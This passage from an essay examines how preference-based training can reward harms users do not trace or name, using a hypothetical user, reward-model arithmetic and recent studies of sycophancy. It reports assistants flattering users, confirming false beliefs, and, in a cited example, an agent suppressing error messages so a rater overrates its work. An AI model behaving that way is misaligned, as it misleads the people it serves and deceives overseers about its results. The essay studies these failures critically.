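| Uptake | A group has the concept, but decision-makers do not adopt it | Listeners who reject patients' own words for an illness | Accept the group's words and pass them on |
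| Application | Everyone has the concept, but the person does not see that it fits her case | A job applicant who knows about discrimination but blames her own CV | Offer the concept, at the risk of suggesting a harm that is not there |

Milano and Prunkl argue that this is an injustice as well as a nuisance, because algorithmic discrimination mostly affects groups that are already badly off, and fragmentation helps hide it.

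Milano and Prunkl give two real cases in which the people affected did not raise the alarm. Researchers found that setting one's gender to female on Google's advert settings page led to fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. Other scientists, running routine checks on hospital data, found that an American health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. These cases support the claim that isolated people can miss what is happening to them. But discrimination was already a familiar concept, and the people affected had only failed to apply it. Neither case shows that isolation has kept people from forming a new concept, which is the part of the argument that matters most for Ruth. Milano and Prunkl concede that missing concepts are often visible only in retrospect, which also makes this part hard to test.

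Their subject is profiling and personalised feeds, so applying the argument to private chats with an assistant takes some care. Chats isolate people more in one way, because everyone who watches a recommended video sees the same video, whereas the assistant writes its answers for Ruth alone, about a subject she might not want to raise with colleagues. But they isolate her less in another way, because she can read everything the assistant has written to her and show it to anyone, while the woman with the job adverts cannot see the ones she did not get.

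Some chatbot users clearly do discuss their experiences with one another. *Unheard and Misunderstood* (Mockaitytė, 2025) describes a study of Reddit communities for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Many of those discussing language models in the ADHD community were frustrated that they could not get the responses they wanted, and 20% of the discussions included complaints of bias towards "neurotypical" people, who do not have such conditions. These users chatted with the models in private but still arrived at a shared complaint and a word for it. However, they already had a diagnosis in common, which they could use to find one another. It is hard to think what Ruth could search for to find people with her problem.

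Fragmentation also has benefits. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that anonymity lets people explore ideas without fear of the consequences, and Ruth may confide in the assistant because nobody else is listening. Making her conversations public so that others could compare them would be a bad idea. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, suggest that an assistant could instead tell users about similar experiences that other users had agreed to share. They do not think this could replace people meeting and organising. Hearing about these experiences could also mislead users, as a suggested cause misled the students in the soundproofed room.

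### Lists of harms with no place for a new one

When Joe in *Enduring Love* phones the police to report that a man is harassing him, the officer asks whether the man has hurt him, threatened him or his property, or tried to blackmail him. Joe keeps answering no and trying to explain, but the officer keeps returning to his questions, then tells Joe that this is not a police matter and ends the call. The stalking later escalates to attempted murder. Joe had a word for his trouble, but, as Clanchy explains, the officer took "harassment" to mean only the things he had asked about.

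A developer can make the same mistake by giving annotators a fixed list of harms. Suppose the list is violence, hate, sexual content, dangerous instructions and encouragement of self-harm. An annotator who read one of Ruth's conversations would tick nothing, and the database would record the answer as harmless. Nobody could tell from that record whether the annotator had seen no harm or had seen one that was not on the list. An "other" box would help annotators who could say what was wrong, as long as nobody sorted their comments back into the five categories.

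Fixed lists make it possible to compare models, and staff can count ticks much faster than they can read comments. But the lists become a problem when the people affected cannot add to them. Milano and Prunkl make this complaint about social media companies, which moderate posts using rigid categories that are meant to work without knowledge of context. Users can report a post, but they cannot change the categories.

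Kay and colleagues describe a kind of harm that such a list is likely to miss. Generative hermeneutical ignorance, as they call it, occurs when an AI model misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural understanding to portray them properly. One example comes from a blogger who wrote in 2023 about AI-generated group selfies, supposedly from different periods of history. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors grinned at the camera like modern Americans, and Aztec warriors smiled alongside Spanish conquistadors.

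According to Kay and colleagues, neither developers' safety mechanisms nor raters' preferences detect such misunderstandings. This is plausible, since the pictures contain nothing violent or obscene, and a rater might be choosing between two pictures that both show the grins. But their paper is conceptual. It reports no test with raters and does not discuss lists of harm categories, so applying their argument to annotation forms is an inference. They also mention a study in which researchers consulted South Asian users to examine how image models erased or misunderstood their cultures. This suggests that the people affected can often describe the problem if asked.

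Mockaitytė looks at feedback forms more directly. In her bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, she reviews published accounts of RLHF to find where the experiences of adults with ADHD might be lost. An annotator who has to choose between two bad answers is stuck, as Ruth would be. If a long answer describes life with ADHD partly well and partly badly, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot separate the good part from the bad. She also notes that small groups of people rated answers for some early models. OpenAI used 40 contractors, mostly English speakers, for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's early work relied on about 20 people, all in the United States.

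The two points about the forms follow from their design and hardly need an experiment. Others are more speculative. Mockaitytė notes that adults with ADHD tend to use more words to tell a story, and worries that if most raters prefer concise answers, training will eliminate the wordier style. But people who tell longer stories do not necessarily want longer answers. In the same thesis, Mockaitytė says that adults with ADHD lose focus faster than other people, which could just as easily make them prefer short answers. Mockaitytė also calls the poor diagnosis of ADHD in adults a clear example of hermeneutical injustice because research has concentrated on children. On Fricker's account, a gap in research counts as hermeneutical injustice only if marginalisation contributed to it.

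The thesis had no participants, and Mockaitytė says that the links she draws between RLHF and hermeneutical injustice are interpretive, not empirical findings. In May 2025 she searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and found no work that mentioned both hermeneutical injustice and large language models. The case that feedback forms lose unnamed harms therefore rests mostly on philosophical argument and on what the forms visibly leave out, and neither Mockaitytė nor Kay and colleagues measured how much gets lost. A small study could begin to measure this by asking adults with ADHD to rate some answers on an ordinary form, interviewing them about the same answers, and counting the complaints that the form had no place for.

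## How an unreported harm becomes a reward

Suppose that on some evenings the assistant shows Ruth two answers and asks which she prefers. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

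chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%.

Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, a program calculates the probability that the current scores give to the person's actual choice, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as a penalty. A choice with a 73% probability adds 0.31 to the total, while one with a 12% probability adds 2.13. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the total, so the choices the model predicted worst have the most influence. If 73 out of every 100 people choose A over B, the total is lowest when A scores about 1 more than B.

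### A pleasing answer with a later cost

Suppose answer A takes Ruth's side in the quarrel. Reading it gives her 2 units of pleasure, but it causes her 3 units of tension the next day, so it leaves her worse off by 1. Answer B suggests letting the matter drop. It gives her only 1 unit of pleasure but causes no tension. The numbers are invented, and the subtraction only works if pleasure and tension fit on a single scale.

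If Ruth judges by pleasure alone, A leads by 1 and she picks it 73% of the time. If she could also see the full cost, A would trail by 2 and she would pick it 12% of the time. If she traces a share s of the cost to the answer, A's lead is 2 − 3s − 1, or 1 − 3s.

| Share of the cost she traces to A | A's lead over B | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% |
| One fifth | 0.4 | 60% |
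| One third | 0 | 50% |
| Half | −0.5 | 38% |
| All | −2 | 12% |

Her preference reverses only when s is more than one third. Below that, a vague suspicion weakens her preference for A, but the reward model still learns that A is better. The same thing happens if some raters trace all of the harm to A and the others trace none of it. The model then favours A until about 38% of raters have traced the harm.

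Collecting more labels from people who trace nothing only makes the developer more certain of a wrong answer. The correct figure for A's lead is −2. With 100 comparisons, a statistician would put the lead between about 0.6 and 1.4, and with 10,000, between 0.96 and 1.04.

The usual check on a reward model would not reveal the mistake either. Developers set some labels aside and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. A model that ranks A first would agree with 73% of those labels, while one that had somehow learned the real effects would agree with only 27%, so developers would reject it.

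### Blaming the length

Ruth might also notice that the conversations wear her out, but blame the length of the answers. Suppose she now takes 3 units off long answers only. A long version of A scores −1 and a short version scores 2. A long version of B, which never harmed her, scores lowest at −2. Training on these scores would produce short answers that take her side. She would still be tense the next day and would need another explanation for it.

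A reward model can also pick out the wrong feature when the labels are right. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. A computer generated the preferences from a known rule, so the labels contained no human error. In nearly all the examples the spoon approached from in front of the face, and the reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It correctly predicted almost 98% of the preferences in a test set, but a robot trained on its scores tended to carry the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. That robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true rule.

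Language models' responses have many surface features that can influence which response is preferred. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for several of these features in human choices and in reward models, and concludes that reward models often rely on them more heavily than people do.

Correcting one such feature can make another worse. For *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but they also sounded more confident, and the model made more mistakes on open-ended trivia questions. The same training without the penalty caused neither problem. The researchers set this penalty themselves, but a reward model trained on the ratings of people who dislike long answers would also penalize length.

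Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can be used to determine whether a correction has removed a bias or just moved it to another feature. They recommend examining what the model writes after retraining and tracking several features at once. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. In Ruth's case, even the recommended checks would help only if somebody had thought to track how often the assistant takes the user's side.

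### Judging from part of the picture

In these examples, Ruth rates answers without seeing everything they do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such a rater. Their rater sees part of what an AI system does, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best given that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything, so even with unlimited data it learns how good the system's behaviour *looks* to the rater, and training maximises that.

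In one example, an AI agent installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed attempt. A rater who is not suspicious enough will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training will then teach the agent to hide its errors.

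Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the system scores better by making people overestimate how well it did. It requires no intention to deceive. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a system does something wasteful to avoid being underrated, such as filling the log with details the rater would rather not read. They prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not the best, training on appearances leads to at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. An assistant that learned to give Ruth answer A would be an example of deceptive inflation, because she overestimates A by the 3 units she does not connect with it.

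A developer who knew what raters could and could not see might try to correct for this. When Lang and colleagues did so in four small simulations, the agent learned the best behaviour in three, while standard RLHF had failed in all four. But they also prove that this correction cannot always work, because two different accounts of what a person values can predict exactly the same choices, and the developer then cannot tell from any amount of data which is true. If Ruth traces none of the harm to A, she makes the same choices whether A does her 3 units of harm, 30 or none. The developer cannot work out the harm from her choices, even with a perfect understanding of how she makes them.

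Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew exactly how a system behaves, and how things usually turn out, could give correct feedback without observing anything. They call this unrealistic, but partial knowledge could still help Ruth. If she knew that conversations like hers tend to leave people tense, she could mark A down without tracing her own tension to it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not among the reward model's inputs. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves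 the service for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

Standard fitting provably ranks answers by how often each one would beat the others on average. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can give too little weight to how much an answer matters to someone. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit for nine users in ten, but worse by 30 units for the tenth, and everyone votes accordingly. A wins 90% of the comparisons, although choosing it over B lowers average welfare by 2.1 units. A harm can therefore disappear from the scores even after the person has noticed it, traced its cause and reported it.

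The learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every answer, for example because raters are equally careless about all of them. Ruth's tension doesn't meet this condition, because it comes with A and not with B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method is guaranteed to recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

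One proposal is to have the reward model produce a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting people's choices. In tests, this method exposed the conflict in a dataset that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. It might also help developers notice the one user in ten who is badly hurt. It would not detect a harm that nobody traces to its cause, because the raters would all agree and the range would be narrow.

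### Why random mistakes do less damage

People who build reward models already expect bad labels, because annotators misread answers, get bored and press the wrong button. Wu found that people often failed to notice when their choice had been swapped, and also tested how bad labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset and reversed the recorded choice in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two kinds of model on the results and measured how much higher, on average, they scored the chosen answer than the rejected one on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

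This lead fell to half its normal size when about 16% of the labels were wrong in DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, hardly changed at first. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to the level of guessing, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

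Most of this follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If 73% of people prefer A and a fifth of all labels are reversed at random, A still wins 64% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead in Bradley–Terry score shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Random reversals pull every win rate towards 50%, and push it past 50% only if they affect more than half the labels.

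The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the signal almost vanished, but reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

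Wu then used the damaged reward models to select answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, the damaged model selected the one it scored highest, and a separate model trained on the original labels scored that answer. With undamaged labels, choosing the best of 64 improved the separate model's score by 0.335. With half the labels reversed, the improvement was about zero, as expected from labels that contain no information. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

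These reward models were small, and Wu did not train a language model with them. Larger models may tolerate more errors. The people who gave the "undamaged" labels could also have missed a slow harm, in which case the judge would have missed it too. The experiments show what happens when labels stop matching what people chose, whereas Ruth's labels do match her choices.

That difference makes her case harder to repair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to correct for random errors by subtracting the expected effect of the reversed labels. The developer has to know what fraction of labels are wrong, and the method fails as that fraction reaches 50%. If people saw everything, 12% would choose A, but 73% do choose it. Random errors would have to reverse about 80% of the labels to produce that change. They would also have to affect only answers like A, so no single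 error rate for the whole dataset would fix the problem.

Averaging across annotators fails for a similar reason. It cancels errors in opposite directions, as when one annotator is too harsh and another too lenient. But people who enjoy a sympathetic answer and do not connect it with the next day's tension all err in the same direction, so adding more of them does not correct the average.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators distressed by their working conditions may come to prefer comforting answers. If a fifth of labels came from such annotators, and distress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split would become 53% to 47%. The comforting answer would gain a lead of 0.12 in reward, and collecting more labels would not remove it. These figures are illustrative, since the paper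 has no data from raters and offers the effect as a hypothesis to test.

Their argument also shows why agreement between annotators is weak evidence that their ratings are good. People who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes, and a developer who checks for agreement will take the resulting consensus as a sign of quality. A simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) is consistent with this. The paper's system learned to predict human ratings from the scores of several AI judges, and it was more robust to random noise in the human ratings than to ratings that were consistently too high or too low.

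### From a wrong score to a changed assistant

When the developer trains an assistant on the reward model, the mistake grows. In the idealised case, training multiplies the assistant's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(d/λ), where d is again A's lead and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and λ is 0.25. A lead of 1 multiplies the odds by about 55, so the assistant now writes A 98% of the time, although raters preferred it only 73% of the time.

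The evidence for this amplification is better for sycophancy, because researchers can check whether the user was wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if raters tend to favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, a well-fitted reward model will have the same bias, even with unlimited data. Mild training with that model will then make the assistant more sycophantic. They also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. In roughly 30–40% of cases, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

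On those questions, picking the top-scoring response from larger pools produced more agreement with the false belief, while on the others it produced more corrections. Stronger selection is therefore harmful where the scores are wrong, even though it helps elsewhere. The test does not show where the wrong scores came from. The raters may have been biased, but a reward model that can't identify the correct answer could make the same mistake.

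Training also produces answers that nobody has rated. If the assistant finds an answer C that pleases Ruth by 3 units and harms her by 6, a reward model that has learned only about pleasure will rank it above A. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an extreme case in which everything people value competes for limited resources and an AI system pursues only some of it. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, everything missing from its objective will have fallen to the lowest possible level. Developers stop training long before that point, and the theorem matters for Ruth only if pleasing her conflicts with protecting her from harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss, at least in theory, by finding out what the objective left out and revising it as they go.

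A real preference model did less damage than the worked example might suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out the kind of distorting responses they had looked for in real conversations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt up to 32 times, then used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best response. Choosing from more responses did not substantially change the share of picks with this potential for harm. The preference model had evidently learned neither to favor such responses nor to avoid them.

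## What the evidence shows about people who approve of harmful interactions

Ruth's thirty approvals are invented, but real users also approve of conversations that may be bad for them. The best evidence comes from three projects published in 2026. Sharma and colleagues examined how people had rated conversations with Claude that put their judgment at risk. Two other teams randomly assigned people to more or less flattering assistants, so they could also test the effects of the flattery.

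### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly graded *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a baseless suspicion that the neighbours are spying on the user, declare a partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave, or write a delicate message that the user sends word for word.

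A Claude model graded conversations from one week in December 2025, on a scale from none to severe, for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. Anthropic reported severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

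These rates are rough. To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the research, objected that false alarms alone could produce a rate below one in a thousand, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. False alarms matter less for the comparison of ratings. If the model mistook an ordinary conversation for a risky one, that conversation's rating would probably be ordinary too, which would make the risky group look more like the others.

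The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three types, and the researchers found the same pattern across subject areas.

The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to go against their values, and these users often showed signs of regret. But approval stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted others because of their false beliefs, and most continued to hold them.

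Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers defined their categories. Under the grading instructions, pushback from the user counts as a sign of a healthy conversation, and easy acceptance counts as a sign of risk. People who accept what they are told presumably press thumbs-up more often than people who argue, so the risky conversations would get good ratings even if users did not care about the risk. Regret was one of the signs of a harmful action, and a user who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to approve. The signs of an adopted false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come close to expressing approval.

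The remaining problem is narrower but still serious for a developer who trains on these clicks. Users who came to believe there was a plot against them were often grateful, and the database would record their gratitude as praise for the answers that misled them.

Regret often goes unrecorded because the researchers could see it only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. A person who sends a message and later regrets it may never go back to tell the assistant. In the December sample, about 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs of a harmful action, and about 1 in 2,100 showed signs of an adopted false belief. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher.

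The data also don't include the same users' ratings of a more careful answer to the same message, a comparison that matters for training. Ruth might have liked answer B just as much if she had seen it. Users who leave ratings are also not typical, and they may have been reacting to some other part of the conversation.

### When people want someone else to decide

Users may approve of these conversations because they want someone to make a decision for them, which is sometimes sensible. Sharma and colleagues accept this and do not count deferring to a parent or a doctor as harmful in itself. But reasonable deference is hard to distinguish from harmful deference.

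The preference model (also called a reward model) that they tested shows how hard this is. It did not favour risky responses overall, but the researchers published several cases in which it scored them higher. In one, a user with a report due at five o'clock is tired and distracted, has not eaten, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One response orders the user to stop, eat whatever is within reach, then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model gave the first response 0.84 and the second −0.14.

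The researchers' AI grader counted the first response as disempowering, but a hungry person with a deadline could reasonably prefer it, and it is hard to see how it would harm them. The grader was also noisy. It sometimes graded responses with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase like "you know best". The test is therefore weak evidence that the responses the model preferred were bad for people.

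The users who regretted sending messages Claude wrote for them are harder to explain by a wish to defer. They had asked for a script, but some later said they should have listened to their own intuition. Their requests did not reliably predict what they would endorse the next day.

### Feeling more certain of being right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. The test material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. Across all the material, which also included requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often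 than people did.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a response that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after flattery than after criticism.

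| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a response said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, at about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to the effects. People who thought an AI had written the response trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it swayed them just as much.

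Participants also rated the flattering responses 9–15% higher for quality. In the two experiments that compared assistants directly, they trusted the flattering one 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", although it was only agreeing with them. A reward model fitted to these ratings would therefore give higher scores to the responses that made people less willing to apologise.

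It is harder to say whether those people were worse off. Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and a participant whose sister had treated her badly may have had good reason not to apologise. Participants also reported only what they intended to do. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person in the dispute, in which 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether any real relationship suffered.

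The experiments also lacked a neutral assistant. The team compared endorsement with disapproval because it had found that people often took neutral responses as approval. The gap could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them humble, or both.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Criticism may therefore account for much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

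A few studies have measured results instead of intentions, and they disagree. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule. People using the ordinary chatbot did no better than those using one instructed to give examples that confirmed their guess. Number puzzles are very different from Ruth's kitchen, but whether someone found the rule doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who was in the wrong.

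Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no such harm when 198 people revised two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, with an assistant's feedback. The final emails were about equally good whether the assistant was candid, ordinary, mildly flattering or very flattering. The emails were fairly easy, so better feedback may have had little to improve.

In their other experiment, which bears more directly on ratings, two hundred people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the same four assistants. The candid one had instructions to put accuracy first while staying respectful, but participants rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the very flattering one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other assistant. However, neither flattering version got significantly better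 ratings than the ordinary assistant, which had no special instructions.

The ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic: in separate tests, it agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time. On this evidence, raters penalise an assistant for disagreeing with them but do not reward it for flattering them more than usual. Training on such ratings would discourage candour more than it would encourage extravagant praise. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people minded the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. If they minded the way it was expressed, a developer could perhaps make a candid assistant more popular without making it less candid.

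### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Ruth's trouble took a month to develop, and an experiment with one conversation would have missed it. The largest of Ibrahim and colleagues' five main studies lasted three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. The neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. People with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters, choosing from topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

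People found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They also felt that it understood them better, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant did not remember earlier conversations. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

But the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its contact with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others, so the difference seems to lie in how they experienced that time. A statistical analysis linked it to whether people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant. The neutral group noticeably did, but this advantage had almost disappeared in the sycophantic group.

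A fifth of a point is a small effect, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI over human advice clearly changed. People in the sycophantic group felt no less understood by others, were no less humble about their opinions, and did not think significantly better of themselves. Their emotional well-being was no different either. Three weeks is too short to show whether the drop in satisfaction would grow, level off or fade.

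Even so, this study comes closest to Ruth's situation, because the same people rated the assistant highly and reported that something else in their lives was slightly worse. A developer who collected only their ratings of the assistant would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better.

In a shorter study, Ibrahim and colleagues supplied some of the comparison missing from the Claude ratings. They had 500 people talk briefly to all three assistants, without labels, and choose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one, so a preference for flattery is common but far from universal. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

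All five studies used a version of GPT-4o from 2024, and assistants have changed since then. Anthropic reports that its models have become less sycophantic over successive generations. In training Claude Opus 4.7, it also used its later study of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, which made up roughly 6% of a million conversations. But GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model than GPT-4o, still showed the problem. It was the ordinary assistant that agreed with users so often in Naveed and Fain's tests.

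### Which kind of harm people were approving of

In most of these findings, people did not notice the harm. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs and the participants who became surer that they were right had no sense that anything was wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that people who solved problems with a sycophantic chatbot also did not notice when it led them to rely on it too much. An outsider can identify such harm fairly easily when a user believes in an imaginary conspiracy, but much less easily when a user has decided not to apologise to a brother.

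The lower social satisfaction in the three-week study is the best candidate for an unattributed harm. Participants reported it themselves and kept approving of the assistant. But a difference this small shows up in the average of hundreds of people, and it may also have gone unnoticed, since perhaps none of them felt any worse than before.

We have the least evidence about harms that people cannot name. The closest example is the Claude users who regretted their messages, some of whom said that sending them had felt "like playing someone else's game". Approval was low in such cases, so ratings may still reflect a harm that people can only half describe. The damage probably showed up more easily in these ratings because, unlike Ruth's, it came quickly and from a particular message.

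Other users already have words for the problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9% of the ChatGPT user discussions it examined. Some users pointed out that constant validation can isolate a person by making them feel justified in cutting people off. In the version where Ruth suspects the conversations, she might recognise part of her experience in that remark and find it easier to explain to her friend.

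None of the three main projects was designed to find people who feel uneasy about an assistant and cannot say why. Such people could have pressed thumbs-up, thumbs-down or, like many users, nothing, and a transcript contains only what they thought to type. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users about how the conversations affected them.

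## Interviews that test the question and help people describe an experience

If an interviewer simply asked Ruth how her evening conversations affect her, she would probably say that they are a comfort and that the winter has been long. Researchers have more careful ways of asking. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer finds out how someone understood a question and arrived at an answer, usually to fix the question. In a micro-phenomenological interview, the interviewer helps someone recall one moment in detail. A developer could use cognitive interviews to improve a rating form, and micro-phenomenological interviews to learn what happens while a person reads an answer.

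### From the question to the answer

Survey researchers and psychologists developed cognitive interviewing together in the 1980s. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a training guide, builds on a model by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, in which answering a question has four stages:

1. **Understanding.** The person works out what the question, and each word in it, means.
2. **Recall.** They search their memory for what they need, either by going through events one by one or by estimating.
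3. **Judgment.** They decide how much effort to make and how honest to be, and may prefer an answer that makes them look good.
4. **Response.** They fit the answer in their head to one of the options on offer.

QRCA Views' *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (2026), an article for practising interviewers, still uses the same four stages. An answer can go wrong at any stage, and the record does not show which one.

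One of the two ways interviewers study these stages is to have people think aloud while they answer. Willis describes someone who was asked how many times they had talked to a doctor in the last 12 months. They wondered whether to count a neighbour who was a doctor, their children's paediatrician and a chiropractor, and gave up without answering. The question had not made clear whose health it was about or who counted as a doctor.

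Thinking aloud leaves little room for bias because the interviewer says very little, and it can bring up problems that nobody expected. But many people are bad at it, even after practising by counting out loud the windows in their home. It may also make people think harder than they normally would, which could change their answers.

The other way is to ask follow-up questions, or probes. Typical probes are "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?", "How did you arrive at that answer?" and "Was that easy or hard to answer?" Interviewers usually ask them straight after each answer, because by the end people may forget what they were thinking and make up an explanation.

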